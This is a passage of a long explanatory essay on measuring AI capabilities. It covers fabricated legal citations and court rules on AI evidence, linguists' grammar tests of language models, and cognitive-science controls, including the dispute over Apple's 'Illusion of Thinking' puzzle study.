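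Changes over time are a bit more informative. Charlotin's quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. AI use has almost certainly grown, which by itself would raise the count, so the fall suggests that models make fewer errors, lawyers check more, or courts write about the errors less often. We can't tell which from the count alone.

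The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The database's total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 cases it listed for the whole quarter. At least some of the additions must have been older decisions that Charlotin had just found, so the counts for recent quarters will probably keep growing.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that this doesn't establish who errs more often. His list also includes suspected and disputed incidents. In the US data, courts named the AI tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but we can't tell which is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each.

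The two men who keep these lists disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin says he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered." His view is more credible because he has built a commercial tool for checking references, which gives him a financial reason to say the opposite. Lee expected the technology to have more or less solved the problem by now and says he was proved wrong. Both could be right, since a rare error can still be serious for the people it affects.

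Science has a better count because it comes from checking papers, not only from collecting complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. The 111 million references include other years, so the rate for 2025 was at least one in about 760. The rate for references written by a model is presumably much higher, since many of the papers were written without one.

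### Audits and trials

To measure a tool's error rate, researchers have to choose the questions and grade every answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford (2025) did this for legal research tools that use retrieval. These tools search a database of legal documents, and the model then writes its answer from the results. Some vendors had advertised retrieval as a cure for fake citations.

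The researchers asked each tool more than 200 questions, some of which contained a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so the measure covers misread cases as well as invented ones. The tools' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted that range in June 2026, but the products tested date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced the underlying models. The questions were also harder than the ones lawyers usually ask, and the rates are per answer rather than per citation, so they can't be used in the calculation for a 20-citation brief.

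The comparison between two of the tools has held up better. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A buyer who compared only their hallucination rates would have thought them equally good.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, compared AI products with lawyers, which the Stanford audit had not done. For its legal research report of October 2025, it gave 200 questions to three specialist tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools but did worse on the quality of its sources. Lexis and Westlaw did not take part, so the report doesn't show whether the products in the Stanford audit had improved.

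Lawyers did worse than every product, even though their profession demands perfection. The rule that every citation in a filing must check out was never based on a measurement of how often lawyers' citations do. Without that baseline, it is easy to compare AI with an imaginary lawyer who makes no mistakes.

Most lawyers who use these tools edit the output, and a randomized trial can measure the result. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), 127 law students completed six legal tasks using Vincent AI (a retrieval tool), OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI, assigned at random. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made the students considerably more productive on most tasks. Students produced deeper analysis with o1-preview but also more hallucinations. With Vincent AI, they produced roughly as many hallucinations as they did without AI.

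Because the assignment was random, the tools very likely caused the difference, rather than the kind of student who likes using them. But the participants were students who faced no judge, and a lawyer who could lose a licence would presumably check more carefully. The models are also two years old, so the trial is better evidence that quality and citation errors can rise together than of how large either effect is now.

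### How often models guess

A model that doesn't remember a case can say so or make one up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on law and other subjects that a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions the model did not answer correctly}}.$$

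In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

People easily misread the 59% as the share of Astra's answers that are wrong. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a model that knows nearly everything can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. Here are two invented models with the rates of 59% and 11%, on 1,000 questions:

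| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong | 59 | 66 |
| Declined to answer | 41 | 534 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

Model B is far more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly, but a larger share of the answers it does give are false. A lawyer checking a brief mostly cares about that share, shown in the bottom row. The hallucination rate matters more to a lawyer with an obscure question that neither model is likely to answer correctly.

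The word "guess" also slightly overstates what was measured, because the score for a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had no idea or had learned something false. The test measures what models remember. A legal tool that searches a database before answering may do much better, or it may find a real case and misread it.

Fear of sanctions should make a lawyer more cautious than any of these models. If a good citation is worth 1 and a bad one costs $C$, citing a case that is sound with probability $p$ is worthwhile only when

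$$p > \frac{C}{1+C}.$$

The third batch of First Proof penalized a wrong proof as much as it rewarded a right one, so submitting a proof made sense only if it was at least 50% likely to be right. If citing a fake case does 99 times as much harm as citing a real one does good, a lawyer should be at least 99% sure a case is real before citing it. A developer whose customers mostly ask trivia questions has much less reason to train a model to answer only when it is that sure.

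### When AI output is the evidence

Lawyers use a different standard when someone offers AI output as evidence. A program that compares two faces, or two works of art, may have produced thousands of results, but the court has to decide whether to believe one of them. Because the court can't look up the right answer, it asks about the program's method.

The US Supreme Court told federal judges in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) to make sure an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. A judge may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case.

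The side offering the expert has to show that these conditions are more likely than not to hold. The judge therefore has to be more than 50% confident that the method is reliable, but the rule doesn't specify how often a method must be right to count as reliable. How much error a judge tolerates will depend partly on how serious a mistake would be, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, but not clearly when there is no expert. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

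The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Under the version it published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* records that the text made an exception for simple scientific instruments.

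Lawyers disagreed about nearly every part of the proposed rule, according to the comments described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said prosecutors were already presenting AI results without experts. Some wanted to require an expert every time, and others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

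In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice. The new draft repeats Rule 702's four requirements. It ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result, but lets a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note's example of such proof is convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The note also tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to those of the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it.

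The note says courts should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how it reached them. But a party can still get the results admitted if an expert shows how developers trained the system and that validation studies found few errors. A high enough success rate can therefore substitute for an explanation, though some cognitive scientists would disagree.

None of this is law, and the committee decided not to put the new draft out for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could take effect in more than three years at the earliest. The drafters scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether they needed a rule. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the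 project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

If a court applied these requirements to a legal research tool, Charlotin's database would be almost useless because it contains no error rate. The Stanford audit is much closer to what the note describes, but a judge would still have to ask whether a 2024 test of one product is relevant to its 2026 replacement.

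### Sound citations and sound reasoning

A fake case is a much weaker reason to distrust the rest of a document when a model wrote it than when a lawyer did. A lawyer who invents a case has almost certainly lied, because people don't make up a docket number and pages of a judicial opinion by accident. A model can produce a fake case by the same process it uses to cite real ones, and the argument around it may be good. The fake may even support a correct statement of law for which many real cases exist.

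Citation accuracy and good legal analysis don't always go together, as was the case for the students who used o1-preview. The rate of fabricated citations also can't be a good measure of reasoning. If a model invents one in 20 of the cases it cites, a harness that looks up every case and deletes the ones that don't exist will reduce that rate to zero without changing how well the model reasons.

A student who correctly applies a fictional precedent in an exam has shown some legal skill, and law schools often set exams like that. Some lawyers would object that legal reasoning just is reasoning from authority, so an argument from a case that doesn't exist isn't a legal argument at all. They are right about the brief, because a court can't act on it, however well argued it is. But the objection doesn't distinguish an argument's premises from the reasoning that connects them.

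The objection is stronger when a model misreads real cases. To work out what a case decided, a lawyer has to separate the reasons necessary to the result from the judge's passing remarks, and consider whether different facts would have changed the outcome. This is a large part of what people mean by legal reasoning. A model that repeatedly cites real cases for things they didn't decide is probably either bad at this reasoning or citing cases it hasn't read.

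Most of the public argument has been about invented cases, which are easy to count and more newsworthy. To find out whether a model can reason about law, a tester could give it the full text of a real decision, so it has nothing to look up, and then change one fact at a time. A good lawyer would change the answer only when the changed fact mattered.

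## Grammar tests and the linguists' question of competence

Linguists have long worked by changing one thing in a sentence and asking native speakers whether they still accept it. English speakers accept "The moons emerge" but reject "The moons emerges". Only the verb ending differs, so the ending must be the problem. Linguists call two sentences like these a minimal pair and use such pairs to study competence, which in linguistics means what speakers know about their language, mostly without being able to explain it.

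Nobody can directly observe a speaker's knowledge of grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that linguists instead infer what is grammatical from acceptability judgments (speakers' reports of how a sentence sounds), assuming that people tend to find grammatical sentences more acceptable. But acceptability doesn't always match grammaticality. "The ferry that the passenger who the captain had warned missed was late" is grammatical, but most people have trouble with it. Removing "missed" makes it ungrammatical, because a verb is missing, yet it may sound better. Linguists attribute such misjudgments to performance, in this case the limits of short-term memory, rather than to a flaw in the speaker's competence.

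Models are hard to judge by grammar tests because a model that has learned the rules may still fail if it has trouble with the test itself. Linguists disagree about how often this happens.

### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) directly asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct. They asked about each sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model, and asked 80 people to judge the same sentences.

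The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. They answered yes to 75% of the questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Davinci3 answered yes 89% of the time, and its totals imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers about a fifth of the time when a question was repeated. People were more consistent and much better at spotting the ungrammatical sentences.

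In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature, and computed the probability the model assigned to each by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A model scored a point if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

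On this measure, models that had appeared to do very badly scored at or near the maximum on every construction except centre embedding, the kind in the ferry sentence. People judged those sentences correctly only 47% of the time. The lower the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model gives "The moons emerge" a probability of 4 in a billion and "The moons emerges" 1 in 10 billion, but answers yes when asked whether each sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues' method would score it 100% on this pair, while Dentella and colleagues' method would score it 50%, the average score for random guessing.

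The instructions also affected the scores. People in the original study had to press a key for "correct" or "not correct", while the models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave models the same instructions as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people had, though the two older models stayed near chance. The answer key was also open to dispute. It listed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants judged sentences of that kind to be fine.

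The original team replied in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) that more than half of the sentences in the new analysis were not in the original study, and that the analysis had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it ended in the right letter. Their main objection was that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with a paired sentence. If probability measured grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones below it. The best cut-off they could find sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other, about the same as the models' original scores.

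### Why improbable sentences can be grammatical

Linguists have distinguished probability from grammaticality since the 1950s. Noam Chomsky's example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers recognize as grammatical even though hardly anyone would have said it before he wrote it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain why minimal pairs work as tests of a model's grammar and probability cut-offs don't.

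In their account, a speaker first chooses a message $m$, with probability $P(m)$, and then puts it into words, making a mistake with some small probability $\varepsilon$. If there are $K$ different mistakes to make, the probabilities of the correct sentence and of one particular faulty version are roughly

$$P(\text{good}) \approx P(m)(1-\varepsilon), \qquad P(\text{bad}) \approx P(m)\,\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}.$$

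Dividing the probability of the good sentence by that of the bad one gives $K/\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the number of possible mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is how often speakers make one. This ratio doesn't depend on the message. If speakers make a mistake 1% of the time and there are ten to choose from, the good sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the bad one.

When two sentences carry different messages, their probabilities also depend on how often people express each message. If people mention one moon more than 1,000 times as often as several, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" will be more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, does rank the two sentences that way. On several English test sets, GPT-2 and a much larger model ranked the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of matched pairs. But when a grammatical and an ungrammatical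 sentence were drawn at random from the whole collection, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and rare words.

This answers the argument about cut-offs fairly well, but it doesn't show that the models represent grammar separately from the other things that make a sentence unlikely. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on sets of sentences. In one set, John craved a glass of cold water, and in the variants he craved a glass of "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". All eight models gave "cold laptops" a lower probability than the scrambled word order, and most gave "cold tears" about the same probability as the scrambled order.

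Leivada and colleagues compare the method to detecting too much salt from a diner's grimace, which works only if nothing else can be wrong with the food. Hu and colleagues could reply that laptops change the message, so their account predicts this result. Both points seem right. A well-made pair can show that a model is sensitive to a rule, but only because a linguist has already ruled out other problems in both sentences.

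Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tried to avoid using probabilities. They recorded the internal numbers that 25 open models used to represent grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, averaged each group, and used the direction from one average to the other to classify new sentences. The method worked across many constructions and to some extent across languages, and properties such as plausibility couldn't fully explain its success. This is better evidence of a general distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences than the result from any single pair of sentences, though the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

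Researchers can rarely use either method on frontier models, because companies generally don't release the models' internals or full probabilities. Linguists therefore mostly have to test these models by asking them questions.

### Retests with newer models

The low scores of 2023 didn't last. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025), the original team reported that GPT-4 got 80% right on four of the harder constructions, against 76% for people. Its lead came from the grammatical sentences, and it still changed its answers slightly more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%). The tests date from September 2023, so the model is now several generations old.

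Results also depended on the language. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 rate sentences in English and Norwegian. In one of the constructions tested, a single question word serves two joined clauses, as in "What did Mary buy and John sell?" GPT-4 was right on 83% of the English sets for this construction and 29% of the Norwegian ones.

It isn't obvious whose judgments a model should match. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to rate seven sentences that critics had used as evidence of models' failures. The average ratings contradicted the critics' answer key on six of the seven. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.60, which could easily be chance with so few sentences. The correlation rose to 0.89 when GPT-4o was told to answer as a linguist who studies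 how people actually use language. When told to answer as an expert in Chomsky's tradition, it agreed with the answer key on five of the seven, as did the newer GPT-5.1.

GPT-4o could produce the judgments of ordinary speakers or of a school of theorists, depending on the instructions, which makes it harder to infer the model's competence from its answers. A person's judgments are useful evidence because they presumably come from one grammar in that person's head. GPT-4o's answers may reflect what it has learned about English speakers and linguists as well as what it has learned about English.

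The hardest recent test uses official standards instead of ordinary speakers' judgments. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to test rules that English doesn't have, such as Finnish vowel harmony, which limits the vowels that can occur together in a word. The best of 53 models scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That would mean getting 68% right if half the sentences were bad and the model accepted bad sentences as often as it rejected good ones. In fact, accepting bad sentences was the more common error, much as in 2023.

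Those scores are a poor guide to how many mistakes a model would miss in an ordinary letter, because Burkert and colleagues kept the sentences that were hardest for models. The comparison with translation is more informative. Models that translated competently were often close to chance at spotting the errors, so a publisher shouldn't assume that a model that translates well can also proofread well.

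### Explaining grammar

People usually follow the rules of their language without being able to state them, but Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Explain-then-Process* that large models could explain a grammar rule and then fail to apply it when choosing between two sentences. Putting the explanation into the prompt improved their choices in English, Chinese and Russian. It also helped small models and, combined with step-by-step working, cut their average gap to the large ones from 13 percentage points to about 6.

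Linguists call this kind of task metalinguistic, because it uses language to talk about language. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Gašper Beguš and two colleagues gave models more advanced metalinguistic tasks, asking them to draw the tree diagrams linguists use for sentence structure and to find the rules behind sound patterns. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than the other models they tested.

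Grammar engineers write rules that a computer uses to parse sentences, so they need something more precise than a plausible diagram. *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026) had models write such rules for Cantonese. When GPT-5.4 worked from single sentences, 84% of its rules were accurate, compared with 72% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. This measure doesn't penalize a model for rules it left out, and a set of mostly correct rules can still produce a bad parse.

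Skill at linguistic analysis is good evidence that a model can help a linguist, but weaker evidence that it has competence in the linguists' sense. A person can learn to diagram Latin sentences without being able to hold a conversation in Latin, and most native speakers of English have never drawn a syntax tree.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky and several others have a deeper objection, which no score on an English test could resolve. Human languages vary a great deal, but some conceivable rules seem never to occur. For instance, no known language marks a verb by putting an ending exactly four words after it. A theory of human language should explain why. Chomsky argues that if a model could learn a language with such a rule as easily as English, it would not help explain why people have the languages they do. A theory that allowed every conceivable rule would be consistent with all human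 languages, but it would not explain why they lack some of those rules.

Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) noted in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* that hardly anyone had tested this. They altered a collection of English text to create a range of impossible languages, then trained a small GPT-2 from scratch five times on each. Some of the languages shuffled the words in every sentence, and others reversed all or part of it. In the subtlest ones, the marker for a singular verb came four words late, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

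GPT-2 learned ordinary English best. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, and shuffles within groups of three words were much easier. The models trained on displaced verb markers differed little overall, so Kallini and colleagues measured how strongly each model predicted the marker in its proper place. The model trained with the marker right after the verb predicted it most strongly, but the others still learned the counting rule.

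So the claim that models learn everything equally well is false, at least for GPT-2 and these languages. It is much less clear whether GPT-2's preferences resemble ours, because a random shuffle destroys most of the patterns in a text, and any learner that relies on patterns would do badly with it. Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argues that the impossible languages models have trouble learning are merely more complex or random, and that the models' success with some other impossible languages already rules them out as models of human learning.

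The verb-marker test is better, but Leivada and colleagues describe a flaw that Tim Hunter found in it. The impossible language and the control aren't a minimal pair, because they differ in two ways. The impossible language's rule relies on counting words, and it also separates the marker from its verb. People have no trouble with separation alone, as in "She looked the number up". A proper comparison would use two languages that both separate the marker, one by counting words and the other by putting it after a whole phrase.

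Later experiments have given mixed results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found that GPT-2 learned English more easily than reversed English or a version whose negation depended on counting words, but the comparison used only one trained model per language. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the comparison to several real languages. GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, but no general boundary separated the real languages from the impossible ones. Leivada and colleagues point out that an impossible version of Italian was slightly easier to learn than Italian. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary either, and its models often did better on the impossible versions.

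The boundary between possible and impossible human languages is also unsettled, which makes it hard to say in any precise sense that a model fails to draw it. Linguists don't agree on which languages are impossible or why, and nobody can ethically raise a child on a counting language to find out. Brain imaging offers some evidence, since the brain's language areas become less active as people process impossible structures, but it covers only a few invented rules.

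### A theory of language or an able user of it

Some linguists and cognitive scientists think models matter to linguistic theory regardless of the results on impossible languages. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that models learn syntax from statistical relations between words, which he says some linguists in Chomsky's tradition had thought impossible. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald make a related case in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. Both also worked with Kallini on the impossible-language experiments, and in their joint paper they point out that GPT-2 acquires complex structures despite having no strong built-in knowledge of grammar. This is relevant to the old question of how much grammar a child has to be born with.

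Kallini and colleagues also suggest why GPT-2 favours natural languages. The model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, which works best when words that predict each other are close together. People also process speech as it arrives, so they may face a similar constraint. If so, some features of human language might come from how we process it, without an inborn rule.

This shows that a system without an inborn grammar can learn a great deal of syntax from text, but not that children learn that way. Piantadosi criticizes the linguist David Adger, but Leivada and colleagues object that Adger was writing about how humans work out syntax. Bowers adds that models need many orders of magnitude more language than a child hears. Experiments that limit a model to the amount of language a child hears are therefore more relevant to the theory of inborn grammar than a frontier model's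 performance is.

How well a model uses language is almost independent of how good a theory of human language it is. A pocket calculator adds better than any child but is useless as a theory of how children learn to add. GPT-2, by contrast, is a model nobody in 2026 would use to write a letter, but it is central to the theoretical debate because it is practical to retrain on invented languages. A company can rely on a frontier model for its correspondence even if Chomsky is right about impossible languages, and a perfect letter from that model is not evidence against him.

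### Form and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender's objection concerns what models can do. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (the words and their arrangement) cannot learn what the words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. It can keep up small talk, but when one islander describes an attacking bear and asks for help, it has nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the words to things in the world.

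Her position hasn't changed with the newer models. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that today's chatbots are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form", and that readers supply the meaning. To understand a sentence, we ask what its author must have been trying to convey, so we imagine a mind behind any fluent text. People did this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase.

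This is a good reason to distrust an impression of understanding, but it doesn't apply to results that don't depend on a sympathetic reader, such as the Riemann proof, which a computer checked. Bender could answer that a formal proof is the purest case of manipulating form, since the checker tests only whether each line follows the rules. If so, a system can do much more with form alone than the octopus example suggests, and the absence of meaning would matter less in mathematics than in a conversation about a bear. Some models also now learn from images and sound, so "only form" describes them less well than it described the models of 2020.

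Bender also holds that a benchmark score can't support a claim about "reasoning" without a theory of how the system produces its answers. A programmer would probably reject this demand, since one who only wants to know how often a tool works doesn't need such a theory.

Bender also discusses a pair of sentences that tests meaning in the way "emerge" and "emerges" test grammar. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" most likely means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the protestors. A translator into French has to work out which group is meant, because the French word for police is feminine and the pronoun changes. Bender accepts that surface patterns can often produce the right pronoun, but thinks the general case requires understanding the text and knowing something about police and protestors. One correct translation therefore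 doesn't show that a model understands the text, particularly since this pair has been in print since 1972 and any large model has probably seen it.

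## Altered tasks and controls in cognitive science

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to deal with subjects that get the right answer without understanding. These subjects can't explain themselves, and people readily see more understanding in a baby or a dog than is there. So these psychologists credit a subject with an ability only after ruling out simpler explanations. They alter the task so that a subject with the ability will still succeed but one relying on a shortcut will fail.

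The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognize composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Hans could perform without his trainer, and in 1904 an official German study declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answer and questioners whose faces Hans couldn't see, and Hans failed with both. He had been stopping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression, which Pfungst himself made even when he tried not to.

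The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and argues that AI researchers mostly skip such controls. Her other example shows how long they can take. In 2007 a team reported that babies as young as six months, after watching a puppet struggle up a hill, reached for a puppet that had pushed it up rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team answered in 2015 that the new scenes had made it hard to tell what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger replication, across 37 laboratories, found no significant preference for the helper.

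Machines can also rely on shortcuts. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. The essay also describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 190, but a solver that assumes every number must be added or subtracted will answer 185. All the models in the test did substantially worse with details like these.

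### The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles

The best-known dispute about altered tasks began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by an Apple team that included four of the same researchers. The team gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Checker Jumping starts with a row of red checkers facing a row of blue ones, and the two colours have to swap places without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Software checked every move and failed the whole solution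 if any move was illegal.

The team mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Ordinary models matched or beat their reasoning versions on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning versions were better on medium ones, and both failed on the largest. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, even though most of their token allowance was unused.

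Performance also depended on the type of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. When they put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason beyond a certain complexity.

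### How length defeats a correct method

Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move $n$ discs, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. If this takes $M(n)$ moves,

$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1,\qquad M(1)=1,$$

which gives $M(n)=2^n-1$. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number, although no single move gets harder to work out.

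Suppose a solver knows this method, gets each move right with the same probability $p$, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of finishing is $p^{2^n-1}$.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of finishing at 99% per move | Chance of finishing at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

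Both of these solvers use the right method throughout, yet a graph of either one's accuracy would look like a collapse. The real results partly fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its puzzles with eight discs and collapsed at nine. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce about 17% at eight discs and 3% at nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts, so the length of the solution alone could explain the drop.

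A larger version of the experiment has the same problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They expected accuracy to fall gradually if a model reasons algorithmically and abruptly if it matches patterns. But they also give the formula behind the table above, which implies that accuracy also falls abruptly for a solver that follows the right algorithm and makes rare mistakes.

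The position of the first mistake is better evidence against the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disc solution are exactly the 10-disc solution, so a solver that applied the method but made errors at a constant rate should get about equally far on both. Unless the difference was due to chance, Claude was not following the method consistently.

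Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it failed slightly sooner, at eight discs. This shows that random word choices didn't cause the collapse. An accumulation of slips could still have caused it, since a model can get a move wrong without any randomness.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, the study had a reply. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

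One objection was that the models didn't have enough space to write out the answer. At roughly ten tokens per move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000, so they could not have listed a solution for 13 discs, however well they reasoned. Lawsen also considers a limit of 100,000 tokens, which would still be too small for 14 discs. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. An early version of Lawsen's reply put the limit on discs much lower because it assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. He revised it when readers pointed out that they don't.

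He now thinks that models cut their answers short before they run out of space, and he cites a transcript in which a model stopped to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early may explain unfinished lists, but it can't explain wrong moves. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs, which seems right, and kept their conclusion about the smaller ones.

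Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The Apple team had used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, but six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that size, so the models were given zero for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. The team now leaves out the unsolvable puzzles and replies that the models mostly failed at three pairs anyway.

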